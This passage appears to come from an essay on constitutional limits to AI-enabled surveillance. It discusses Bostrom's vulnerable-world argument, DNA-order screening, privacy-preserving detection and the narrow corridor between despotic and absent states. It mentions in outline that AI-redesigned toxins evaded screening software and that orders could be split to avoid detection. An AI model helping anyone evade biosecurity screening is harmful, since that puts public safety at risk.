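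The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much more serious reason to avoid permanent limits in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass.

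His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or to stop states from doing such things.
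- People's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

If a few people anywhere could destroy a city, police would have to catch nearly all of them beforehand. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI reporting suspicious behaviour to human officers. He named it the "freedom tag" to remind readers how a government could abuse it, and he offered it as a thought experiment rather than a policy. But if the world is vulnerable in this way, a constitutional ban on mass surveillance could be disastrous, and 38 states might not ratify its repeal in time. Biology is the most plausible source of such a danger, and Amodei notes that attackers there may have a strong advantage over defenders.

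Surveillance might be a poor defence even then. Suppose a billion people could make a weapon and one in ten million of them would try each year. Surveillance that stopped 99% of those 100 attempts would still let one through every year. If controls on a crucial ingredient cut the number of people able to make the weapon to 100,000, the same share of willing people would produce one attempt a century, and the controls would not require files on anyone else. Madison's advice about threats to liberty was similarly to "remove the pretext for them".

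Governments already control nuclear materials this way, and many companies that make DNA to order check requests against a list of dangerous sequences. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and the software makers' fix did not catch everything. A determined buyer might also avoid screening by using a small lab's own DNA printer. Congress could require screening for every seller and printer, and testers could keep checking whether AI models help people build such weapons.

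A buyer could also split an order among ten companies so that each piece looked harmless. To detect this, the companies would have to compare orders, but cryptographic methods would let them find a dangerous combination without seeing each other's customer lists. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, 2025) recommends tools of this kind, which reveal a particular fact without revealing the whole dataset. It also suggests "authorized privacy piercing" in narrow, well-defined circumstances. In the DNA example, a judge could let investigators learn the buyer's name once the system found a dangerous combination.

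A government could change what the system looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on users' devices against known images of child abuse. It dropped the idea after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material. A statute could reduce this risk by restricting such systems to physical hazards on a published list and letting outside experts verify that the software searches for nothing else.

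None of these measures would work if the ingredients were as common as glass and metal. Bostrom's argument would then be hard to reject, although such a surveillance system could itself give a dictator permanent control. Nobody has shown that a technology this dangerous can be made from such common ingredients. A reasonable law would therefore not allow the surveillance to be built in advance, but it might let Congress authorise a specific programme against a demonstrated danger, provided that a very large majority approved it and it expired automatically within weeks.

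### The narrow corridor

Bostrom fears a state too weak to stop a small group, while civil libertarians fear one too strong for anybody to stop. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson address both dangers in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state that dominates society a "Despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to keep order or protect rights an "Absent Leviathan". They argue that liberty survives in the corridor between them, where a capable state faces a society organised well enough to control it, and that state and society must keep growing stronger together to stay there.

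*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to trace countries' paths through this scheme. Britain and the United States stayed inside the corridor, with the United States leaning slightly more towards the state. China left it for state dominance after 1949, as Iran did after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ended with a weak state and a weak society. These results closely match the book's account but offer only limited confirmation of it, because the models may have learned that account in training.

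Bullock and colleagues think advanced AI could push a free country out of the corridor between an overbearing state and an ineffective one. Cheap monitoring would help the state watch everyone and punish every minor breach. But people could also use AI to create false identities and opaque financial structures, or run so many agents that officials could not keep track. They also cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. If AI replaces many workers, people could lose some of that leverage over the state.

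A surveillance ban alone would leave officials with better AI than the people and overseers who must challenge them, so equal access to AI matters too. The government still needs enough power to inspect laboratories and pursue suspects with a warrant. Madison warned Jefferson that a government with too little power tends to grow weaker until abuses of liberty provoke a sudden swing to too much power. If an engineered virus killed 100,000 people because nobody had screened a DNA order, voters might well demand the surveillance these laws are meant to prevent.
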